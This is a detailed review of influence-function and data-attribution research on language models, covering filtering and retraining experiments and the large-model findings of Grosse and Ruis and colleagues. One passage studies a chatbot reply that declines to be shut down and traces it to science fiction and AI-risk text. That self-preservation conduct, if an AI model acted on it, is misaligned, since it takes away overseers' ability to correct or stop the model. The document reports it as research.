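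BM25 only needed to match words to score 100% on reflexives. The filter removed every sentence containing a word like "himself" or "themselves", so any search for those words returns only filtered sentences. K-FAC's correct results were mostly word matches too. For reflexives, 96% of its correct results contained the same pronoun as the query.

One way to separate text matching from influence is to compare queries the model has learned with queries it hasn't. A method that only matches text should do equally well on both. Sindlinger and colleagues found higher precision for learned queries under nearly every definition of learning they tried, so the scores seem to reflect something about what the model learned. But the difference was rather small for reflexives and wh-islands.

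### Why the ranking needs an incorrect sentence

The precision figures come from a ranking by contrast. If $I(m, s)$ is the influence score of training sentence $m$ for a sentence $s$, the contrast is

$$\Delta I(m) = I(m, s^+) - I(m, s^-),$$

where $s^+$ is the correct version and $s^-$ an incorrect one. A training sentence about injured boys might have a score of 0.50 for "The boy hurt himself" and 0.49 for "The boy hurt herself", while a sentence about a king who crowned himself has scores of 0.20 and 0.05. Ranking by the correct version alone puts the injured boys first. The contrast puts the king first, with 0.15 against 0.01, because it cancels most of the support that both versions share.

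Ranking by the correct version alone worked about as well as the contrast for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but it found far fewer of the filtered sentences for reflexives and negative polarity items. An investigator who starts with a single output therefore has to choose an alternative to compare it with, and that choice may affect the ranking.

Using cosines makes the cancellation less exact. Let $a$ be the gradient from the words the two versions share before they diverge, and $b^+$ and $b^-$ the gradients from the words that follow. With dot products, the contrast depends on $(a + b^+) - (a + b^-) = b^+ - b^-$, and the shared part disappears. With cosines, each sum is first divided by its own length, which leaves behind

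$$a\left(\frac{1}{\|a+b^+\|} - \frac{1}{\|a+b^-\|}\right).$$

An ungrammatical word is usually more surprising, so the sentence containing it probably has the larger gradient. The contrast would then still give some credit to training sentences that only support the shared words.

The contrast also disadvantages BM25 on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 ranks sentences that mention France highly, whether or not they mention Paris. Its precision improved substantially when it ranked by the correct sentence alone, so its low score with the contrast is not evidence against its lead on earlier fact-tracing benchmarks.

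### World facts

The facts came from BEAR, a set of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as a country and its capital. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. Common Corpus supported few of these facts, so Sindlinger and colleagues also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They restricted the test to facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences.

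For each fact the full model knew, the filter removed every sentence that mentioned both of its entities. It also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 sentences or more. Deleting every mention of a common entity such as France would have changed the whole corpus. Accuracy on the supported facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% with Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% with Wikipedia.

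| Corpus | Both models right | Only the full model right | Only the filtered model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 61 | 52 | 30 | 458 |
| Wikipedia | 398 | 261 | 158 | 2,404 |

Accuracy fell only slightly because the filtered model's gains partly offset its losses. It got 261 (40%) of the 659 facts that the full Wikipedia model knew wrong, but got 158 facts right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering removes competing answers. For instance, a model trained without most of the text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

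Training noise could have the same effect. Each model comes from a single training run, and the two started from the same parameters but saw their data in different orders. If noise accounted for all 158 gains and caused as many losses, more than half of the 261 facts kept as queries would not depend on the filtered text. Training a second model on the full corpus with a different data order would show how many answers change by chance. Without that comparison, low precision on these queries is weak evidence against the attribution methods.

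The highest precision at ten was 35% with Common Corpus and 26% with Wikipedia, and TrackStar scored slightly higher than K-FAC. A random ranking would score close to zero. But the search was easier than searching the full corpus, because the candidates for each fact included all the filtered sentences and only five million of the roughly 150 to 190 million others. This made the filtered sentences about 30 to 40 times as common as in the real training data.

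### What the other top-ranked sentences were

Of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 19% mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned only one. Some of the rest used the relation's wording, such as "the capital of", with a different entity or none.

Part of the 66% counts as wrong only because the scoring rule is strict. A sentence had to mention both entities to count as a correct result, but the filter also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the rarer entities, and the test relies on their removal too.

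Others are probably errors. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the use of cosines. In a fragment this short, the name contributes most of the gradient, so its direction can closely match the query's even if the fragment barely changed the model.

But a sentence that mentions only one entity can also be real evidence. If "Buenos Aires" often appears in the training data where a city name fits, the model will give it a higher probability as the answer to any question about a city. This could also explain why the model trained on filtered data still got 398 of the 659 facts right.

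For grammar, most of the top-ranked sentences without the construction were still related to it. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" connects a boy with a masculine pronoun, which could help a model choose "himself" over "herself". For negative polarity items, the top-ranked sentences included some with a negation but no such item, and some with such an item but no negation.

Earlier filtering studies reviewed in the paper suggest that models learn from related sentences. In one, transformers could still handle phrases like "a beautiful five days" after every such phrase was removed from their training text. However, another study inserted invented words into the training data and found that models learned from direct examples but failed to generalize from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't delete the related sentences and retrain, so their experiment can't show whether those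 sentences contributed.

### Deleting the indirect evidence for grammar

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs that experiment for 15 grammatical phenomena. Dai and colleagues trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. The models differed only in their initial parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by influence on test pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect version of a sentence. They then set aside the direct evidence, meaning sentences that a filter recognized as examples of the phenomenon, and deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

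Instead of subtracting two cosines, they computed a single gradient for the loss

$$-\log \sigma(d), \qquad d = \log p(s^+) - \log p(s^-),$$

where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The shared words before the two versions diverge now cancel exactly. The gradient of $d$ has a weight of $\sigma(-d)$, which is 0.5 when the model is undecided and 0.05 when it prefers the correct version by 3. The ranking therefore concentrates on pairs that the model finds difficult.

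Dai and colleagues gave each retrained model the same initial parameters and data order as its original, and tested it on new sentence pairs. In separate controls, they deleted 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency, and the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest, also without direct evidence. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, they also deleted a random 60,000 of the sentences containing it. The table shows accuracy for these five phenomena, averaged over the five models.

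| Phenomenon | Nothing deleted | Random | BM25 | Direct evidence | Influential indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural agreement | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| Agreement across a phrase like "of lights" | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Passive | 86.9% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
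| Phrases like "at least five" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 40.1% |

Deleting the influential indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than random deletion did for all 15 phenomena in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. The effect was fairly specific to each phenomenon. Deleting a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3. EK-FAC had therefore found text that affected accuracy, even though a precision test would count that text as a wrong result.

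The comparison with direct evidence is less fair, because the direct sentences were a random sample and the indirect ones were the most influential available. In the full ranking, direct evidence was over-represented near the top. Sentences with existential "there" and a quantifier made up 1.2% of the corpus but 90% of the 100 most influential sentences for that phenomenon. Sindlinger and colleagues also had their highest precision for this phenomenon.

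For some phenomena, accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. In one, the model should prefer "It's herself who Karen criticized" to "It's herself who criticized Karen". Accuracy was 51% after random deletion and 6% after deleting the indirect evidence. A model that had merely lost the rule might guess rather than nearly always prefer the wrong version. The deletion had removed the sentences that most favoured the correct version and left those that favoured the incorrect one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for phenomena the model hasn't learned well, deletion may only change its preference between two sentence templates. The result still supports the influence scores, but it is weaker evidence about whether the deleted sentences taught grammar.

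The filter also affects which evidence counts as indirect. Both papers test reflexives with the same sentence pairs. Dai and colleagues treat "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect evidence because their filter requires a relative clause in the subject. The same sentence would be a correct result under Sindlinger and colleagues' filter, which matches any reflexive pronoun. An even more direct example, "those products", shows a determiner agreeing with its noun, but it counted as indirect because "products" wasn't on the filter's word list.

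The indirect evidence tended to share grammatical structure with its phenomenon. For the 11 phenomena that allowed a comparison, it met the filter's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as the matched random sentences did.

### Which text teaches a fact

For facts, the closest evidence comes from experiments that choose which text to delete by the entities it mentions, not by attribution scores. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) repeats short stretches of early pretraining for the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open language model. Nadkarni and colleagues picked facts that the model first got right at the end of a stretch and kept getting right afterward. They then replaced documents from that stretch with unrelated ones and trained again, five times for each condition.

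Replacing the documents that mentioned both entities lowered accuracy on these facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity stopped the model from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the model hadn't become worse in general.

This supports the idea that sentences with only one entity can matter. It doesn't show that any particular sentence does, since the larger intervention replaced 17% to 44% of the documents. The model had also been trained on earlier text that Nadkarni and colleagues left unchanged, which may explain why some facts survived the smaller intervention.

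They also used search methods to choose which documents to replace. For SciQ, a set of science exam questions, they replaced the 1,000 documents that BM25, a word-matching method, ranked highest for each question. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48%, while it fell to 59% when a text-embedding method chose the documents. Word matching can therefore find text that a model learns from, but the experiment didn't compare it with an influence method.

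In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a control for the amount of text removed. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English, continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, and tested it on 500 facts in Persian, with five possible answers each.

| Sentences removed from the Persian text | Share removed | Accuracy |
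|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.6% |
| Those with both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All those with the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences that mention neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |

The English model scored 26.0% before it had seen any Persian. Removing sentences with both entities caused less than half of the total fall, and removing a similar amount of unrelated text caused none. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model still learned facts from documents that mention the subject in one sentence and the answer in another. A sentence-level filter would miss these documents, and a precision test based on that filter would count them as errors.

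To settle whether K-FAC's 66% are errors, an experiment would have to delete the one-entity sentences that an influence method ranks highest, and neither experiment does this. The FTRACE-TREX removals came closest, since deleting the examples EK-FAC selected did more damage than deleting the statements of the facts, but they tested only fine-tuning.

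## Influence findings about how large models generalize, and how far they have been tested

The best-known conclusions from influence functions concern language models far larger than any that researchers have retrained to check these conclusions. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that in larger models, influential text is more abstract and influence crosses languages more readily. They also found that influence is spread over many passages and almost disappears when two key phrases swap places. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues argued that models solve simple mathematics problems by applying procedures from their training data, but answer factual questions using documents that contain the answer.

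Both studies applied EK-FAC to companies' internal models and data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the searches. Neither study retrained a model without the pretraining text it had identified as influential. How much to believe each claim therefore depends mostly on other evidence, and some claims have much more of it than others.

### How Grosse and colleagues chose what to read

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" examines four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Scoring the whole pretraining corpus would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so the paper uses two shortcuts. The first scores only the 10,000 passages that best match the query's words, which could miss influential passages that don't share those words. The second scores at least ten million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens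 each, for many queries at once. Most of the published examples come from the second search.

They then skipped passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. If $a$ is the list of a passage's token scores, the rule was to skip it when

$$\frac{\|a\|_2}{\|a\|_1} > \frac{2}{3}.$$

The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence and about 0.04 if 512 tokens share it equally. The skipped passages often looked irrelevant, but Grosse and colleagues do not settle whether these passages were errors or had real influence.

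Many of the queries were replies from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models. The scores therefore concern how a pretrained model became able to produce such a reply, not why the assistant gave that reply instead of another.

Grosse and colleagues checked the scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes adjusting a finished model rather than retraining it. They did this for small networks and, with five queries, for the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF better than the gradient dot product did, and about as well as the much slower LiSSA. Each comparison used only 500 training examples, so it mostly tested ordinary scores rather than the extreme ones at the top of a list of ten million.

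This validation included only one language model, the one whose top passages looked least sensible. Its scores matched the PBRF fairly well, but the passages often shared little more than a phrase with the query. Scores from the 52-billion-parameter model, which produced the most interesting lists of passages, were not compared with the PBRF.

A rough check would have been possible even at that size. Grosse and colleagues interpret a score of 0.1 to mean that adding one copy of a passage to the training data raises the completion's probability by about 10%. A tail-patch test, like the one Chang and colleagues later ran on an 8-billion-parameter model, would at least have shown whether the highest-scoring passages raise that probability more than random passages do.

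### More abstract text in larger models

For a chatbot's reply declining to be shut down, the smallest model's top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the query. One was about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". The largest model's top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and its second described a man close to death in a desert.

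Other queries followed the same pattern. For a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends, the smallest model's top passages included one about a lawsuit over clips that had failed to hold up an elevator car, while the largest model's included a worked calculation of the average number of friends in a group. The pattern was weaker for simple facts. For a sentence about how economists measure inflation, both models' top passages mentioned the consumer price index.

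Grosse and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to read the top passages for seven queries, without telling them where the passages came from. The crowdworkers judged most of the passages relevant. This is good evidence that the lists aren't random, since ten passages picked by chance from ten million would be unlikely to all discuss the dangers of AI. But relevance alone doesn't show influence, because a text-embedding search might also have found relevant passages.

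The trend with model size could come from the activations that go into every gradient. Ignoring curvature, the influence that passes through one layer of the network is

$$\nabla L_q^{\top}\nabla L_m = \sum_{s,t}\,(a_s^{\top}b_t)\,(d_s^{\top}e_t),$$

where $a_s$ and $b_t$ are the activations entering the layer at token $s$ of the query and token $t$ of the passage, and $d_s$ and $e_t$ are the loss gradients at the layer's output. If a larger model represents a lonely computer and a dying man in similar ways, the first product is large and the passage can get a high score. RepSim, which compares activations directly, would probably show the same trend. This doesn't make the influence scores wrong, because a training step on the passage really does affect the query through these products. It means that the trend may tell us about the model's representations at the end of training, and less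 about which text produced the reply.

Small models can also depend on text that shares few words with the query. Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical phenomena and found that the influential indirect evidence was only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar in vocabulary to the test sentences as matched random text. Deleting this evidence still lowered the accuracy of models with just 67 million parameters. They scored influence by comparing correct and incorrect sentences, and scaled the scores so that large gradients didn't dominate. The word matching in Grosse and colleagues' smallest model may therefore partly result from how they scored passages.

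No one seems to have repeated the comparison across model sizes with another attribution method. In the nearest result, Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages state the relevant fact more often for larger models. That also suggests larger models use meaning better, though here the passages become more specific to the query, not more abstract. Bayesian influence functions would be an interesting check, but they have predicted retraining poorly for a language model, so a conflicting result would be hard to interpret.

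Grosse and colleagues also found that the training passages with the most influence on the largest model's replies about shutdown and seizing resources were mostly science fiction and articles on AI risk. They take this as weak evidence that the model was role-playing by imitating such text rather than planning. The evidence is weak because, if a model had learned to plan from a great many examples, each one might have too little influence to appear among the top passages.

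### Influence across languages

Grosse and colleagues took each model's ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and for a sentence about the composition of water. They then translated the two queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same passages again. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence increased with each larger model.

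This claim partly depends on the previous one. The smallest model's passages for the shutdown query ranked highly because they shared English words with it, and translation removes those words. The larger models' passages had a related theme, which translation preserves. One could separate the two effects by giving every model the same passages, chosen for their meaning.

Ruis and colleagues also found influence across languages. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, the influential documents included a Portuguese news story about a climber on Everest. They found answers in documents in other languages eight times for their smaller model and four times for the larger one. They draw no conclusion from this difference, because they only noticed these documents when a keyword matched.

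The Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues provides some evidence from retraining. Their model still did better than chance when trained without any Persian sentence that mentioned a fact's subject. Some of that knowledge may have come from English, but a model can also do better than chance by learning which answers are common. Oji and colleagues tested only one model size, so the evidence for an increase with scale still comes from two queries and one attribution method.

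### Influence spread over many passages

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a passage with a score above 1. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, with a few large values and many smaller ones. Grosse and colleagues conclude that typical replies come from many passages rather than a handful that the model memorized.

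Noise makes influence look more spread out than it is, as the paper acknowledges. If the scores were only normally distributed noise, the top 1% would still account for about 7% of the positive total. The queries where the top 1% account for 52% are clearly different from this, but those where they account for 12% aren't very far from it.

Many copies of the same text can also produce many small scores. As a check, Grosse and colleagues searched for the sources of six famous passages, and the top results always contained the exact words. But for the opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, the top passage for the largest model scored only 0.009, so low scores don't rule out memorization. The argument against memorization is stronger for ordinary replies, because the search by word overlap should have found any near-copies and found none.

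Retraining experiments by Park and colleagues and by Paulo and colleagues both suggest that a behaviour can have many interchangeable sources, which supports the general picture. They don't test how influence is distributed across passages or how large any one passage's share is.

### Reversed phrases

The passages that most influenced "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested whether the order mattered by writing training sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of Astrobia, and scoring their influence. In the query, the office was the prompt and the name was the completion.

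Rewording the sentence left its influence high as long as the name came last, but the influence fell sharply when the name came first. Deleting the words about the presidency from the reversed sentence made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The results were the same for an invented substance and its ingredients.

Translation showed a similar effect. Passages with English followed by Mandarin influenced an English-to-Mandarin query, and Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order cut this influence at least tenfold. In their printed example, the influence fell from 0.116 to 0.030, compared with 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

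Influence findings suggest that a model's lower layers represent the words it has read and its upper layers form its predictions. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first president" changes how the model predicts words about the presidency, but doesn't directly change how it predicts "Zorald Pfaff".

A month later, in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same limitation by training models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When they asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models failed, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. GPT-4 showed a related weakness on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

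This is the best outside confirmation of any of the claims. It comes from different models, doesn't use influence scores, and matches the detailed result that models learn nothing about the relation from the reversed sentence. Grosse and colleagues worry that real training might generalize across word order in ways a local approximation would miss, but it didn't, at least in these fine-tuning runs. The experiments covered names and descriptions, so influence scores are still the only evidence for the translation result.

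### Procedures and answers

Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They sampled six documents from every pretraining batch, for a total of five million documents and 2.5 billion tokens. For each model they used 40 factual questions, 40 reasoning questions and 20 control questions that looked similar but contained the answer. The reasoning tasks were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, solving linear equations for the larger one, and finding the slope of a line for both.

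They calculated the influence of each document on the model's full answer, including its reasoning steps. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the answer's information content, $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$.

The 500 most influential documents contained the correct answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the reasoning questions, they contained a full answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Instead, they contained explanations of the method. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's.

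For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample containing answers to the reasoning steps but ranked outside the top 500. One, which contains "4+5=9", ranked 2,140th for a question that required adding 5 and 4. That rank is still in the top 0.05% of all the documents, so the contrast with factual questions depends partly on where the cutoff is set.

Reasoning questions of the same type also had similar influence scores across the five million documents. For the smaller model, the average correlation between two slope questions was 0.32, against 0.05 between slope questions and a control about a slope. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the same documents support a procedure whatever numbers a question uses.

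The correlation has a simpler interpretation, though. Write each score as $u_q^{\top} g_m$, where $g_m$ is the document's gradient and $u_q$ is the query's gradient after the curvature correction. If $C$ is the covariance of the document gradients, the correlation between queries 1 and 2 over all documents is

$$\frac{u_1^{\top} C\, u_2}{\sqrt{(u_1^{\top} C\, u_1)(u_2^{\top} C\, u_2)}}.$$

This correlation measures how similar the two queries' gradients are. Two answers with nearly identical text will have a high correlation on almost any collection of documents. One pair of the larger model's slope answers, with a correlation of 0.89, differed only in their numbers. Kim and colleagues found that gradients depend heavily on an answer's format, which makes this a serious concern.

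The controls only partly address the possibility that superficial similarity explains the correlation, because two slope solutions resemble each other much more than either resembles a control answer about a slope. A stricter control would keep the format of the steps and change the procedure. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that formatting explains part of the correlation. For linear equations, they conclude that superficial similarity explains most of it, since only 34 of the 190 pairs had a higher correlation than the best match with an unrelated query. For the larger model's slope questions, 138 of 190 pairs did.

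They also argue that formatting can't be the whole explanation, because two very different answers had a correlation of 0.35. But those answers were to control questions that needed no reasoning, one about a line's slope and the other about bananas on a tree. A correlation of that size can evidently arise without a shared procedure or format.

Ruis and colleagues also found that individual documents influence reasoning less than factual answers, relative to the answer's information content. They infer that the models draw on a broader set of documents when reasoning, but the length of the answers could produce the same result. A worked solution combines many predictions, and a document that supports only one of them counts for less once its score is divided by the information in all of them. In the larger model, the most influential documents had a slightly greater share of the total influence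 for reasoning than for facts, which suggests the opposite of what they infer, although they warn that this could be noise.

### What their retraining tested

Ruis and colleagues retrained models, but only on fine-tuning data. They ranked the examples by their influence on 50 validation questions, removed the top-ranked ones, and fine-tuned five times on the rest. For the reading-comprehension tests DROP and RACE, they used a 7-billion-parameter model.

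| Test | Removed | Random | Gradient dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2, perplexity | 300 passages | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP, accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE, accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Few other studies have shown by retraining that EK-FAC finds data that matters for the accuracy of a model this large. EK-FAC has a clear advantage over random removal on DROP, but its advantage over the gradient dot product is less clear, because accuracy varied by about five percentage points between runs and the dot product did slightly better when removing 1,000 examples.

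These tests show that the scores contain causal information about fine-tuning, but not that the 7- and 35-billion-parameter models learned to calculate slopes from documents about slopes. Ruis and colleagues say that a similar experiment would be extremely expensive even on a subset of the pretraining data.

The researchers also acknowledge that 2.5 billion tokens is only a sample, and that the models might rely on rare documents it missed. They consider this unlikely because the documents they found were plainly relevant and small sums are common in pretraining data. I find that persuasive for arithmetic, but it doesn't settle whether the top-ranked documents were the ones that taught the procedure.

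### Two models with unrelated scores

Ruis and colleagues asked both models 36 of the same questions. The average correlation between the two models' scores for the same question was 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered identically.

They interpret this to mean that the larger model relies on very different data, in line with Grosse and colleagues' findings on scale. But noise in the scores would produce the same result. If each set of scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the same true effects, and their errors were independent, their correlation with each other would be 0.02. Noise also fits better with Khaddaj and colleagues' evidence that small models can often be used to predict how changing the dataset will affect larger ones.

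The two models' rankings seem to agree more at the top than over the full lists. Ruis and colleagues identified 20 documents that contain a method for calculating slopes. Eighteen of them appeared in the smaller model's top 100 lists and eight in the larger model's, so at least six appeared in both. A correlation over five million documents depends mostly on documents unrelated to the question, unless a few extreme scores dominate it.

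### The support for each claim

| Claim | Evidence in the original study | Best outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Influential text is more abstract in larger models | Reading top passages | Another attribution method, on facts only |
| Influence crosses languages more in larger models | Scores for two translated queries | Retraining suggests some transfer, at one size |
| Influence is spread over many passages | Distribution of scores | Retrained models, mostly in fine-tuning |
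| Reversed phrases have little influence | Scores for edited sentences | Independent fine-tuning experiments, for facts |
| Reasoning draws on procedures | Correlations and reading top documents | Related training experiments |
| Factual answers draw on documents with the answer | Search of the top 500 | Retrained models, which also learn from other text |
| Code is important for reasoning | Counts of document sources | Separate pretraining experiments |

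One related experiment on procedures, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), trained models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics, and found that this improved the later training. The data came from algorithmic tasks, so "procedural" has a different meaning there. The result makes it more plausible that models can learn reusable procedures, but it doesn't identify the source of any particular skill.

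Ruis and colleagues cite separate work by Aryabumi and colleagues, which found that code in pretraining improves reasoning. The influence rankings from Ruis and colleagues give this claim weaker support. Code was overrepresented both among the documents that most supported the reasoning answers and among those that most opposed them, and it was also overrepresented for the reasoning controls. The rankings therefore show that code had strong effects in both directions, but not that it helped on balance or mattered only for reasoning.

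### Other explanations for the lists

Large gradients probably account for some of the stranger results. Grosse and colleagues used scores that grow with the size of a passage's gradient. For a query about making paperclips, the smallest model's example was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times, with a score of 0.91, while the largest model's example, on AI risk, scored 0.075. Gradient size may have made the smallest model look more superficial than it was, exaggerating the difference between the two models, but it can't explain why the largest model's lists matched the theme of each query. Ruis and colleagues divided their scores by gradient size before reading the top documents.

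Dilution by irrelevant tokens affects both studies, because each passage had about 512 tokens and only a few might bear on the query. Saturation, a related problem, is a particular concern when comparing facts with reasoning. A model that is almost certain of the 9 in "5 + 4 = 9" gets almost no gradient from a document containing that sum. Ruis and colleagues chose reasoning tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and factual questions, half of which the models got wrong. Documents containing the answers to sums could therefore rank low even if the models had originally learned from them.

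Saturation also changes what the query measures. If the model gives a digit a probability of 0.999 and the opening word "First" a probability of 0.5, the factor of $1-p$ in the gradient is 500 times larger for "First". The influence scores for a worked solution may then reflect its wording more than its arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues observed that the numbers hardly affected the correlations, and they wonder whether the attention layers, which their scores leave out, handle the numbers.

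Kowal and colleagues argue more broadly that tracing a single output favours text with similar wording or structure, even when the investigator cares about a general trait. Their argument applies less to the largest model's lists, whose passages shared few words with the query, though they could still share a tone or a style of dialogue.

Selective reading is harder to assess. Grosse and colleagues' filter removed passages whose influence came from a few tokens, which are often cases of word matching, so it made all the models' lists look more abstract. They also took some of the printed examples for the largest model from second, third or fourth place on the list because those were more interesting. They disclose this, and their appendices give fuller lists and the crowdworkers' summaries. But they didn't publish a count of the abstractly related passages in each list, as judged by people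 who didn't know the model's size. Such a count would have tested the trend with fairly little work.

Sindlinger and colleagues object that studies at this scale never verified that the influential examples had the properties that mattered for the output. In their own tests on smaller models, whether the influential examples had the relevant property depended on which property was tested.

### Whether the kind of text can be right when removal is wrong

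The findings could still be right despite these problems. Influence functions might show what kind of information a model uses even if they are poor at predicting what happens when a developer removes a passage, because a claim about kinds of text requires only that the average score for each kind be informative.

Averaging helps a lot with random errors. Suppose documents that explain a procedure have a true effect one unit higher than other documents, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Individual scores are almost useless. But the difference between the averages of two groups of 500 documents has a standard error of only 0.63, so the higher effect would probably show up.

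Averaging doesn't remove a bias shared by all documents of one kind. If each worked solution's influence score is one unit too high because its format resembles the model's answer, the average will also be one unit too high, however many solutions it includes. Most of the rival explanations are biases of this sort.

The defence is therefore strongest where the investigator has controlled for such biases. In the word-order test, the two sentences had the same words and nearly the same length and style, so the difference in their scores could hardly come from format or vocabulary. The finding also matched the results of independent training experiments. Dai and colleagues' score also compared pairs of nearly identical sentences, and deleting the text it found lowered accuracy. The claims about abstraction and procedures depend mainly on lists of top passages, which have no such control.

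Grosse and colleagues point out that, once the curvature estimate exists, scoring an edited passage takes very little compute. Edited passages could also test the procedural claim. One could take an influential document about slopes, keep its layout, and replace the formula with a wrong one or with the formula for a different quantity. If the score stayed the same, the document's influence probably came from its format. A sharp fall would be much better evidence that the model uses the procedure, though only retraining could show how much the model would lose without it.
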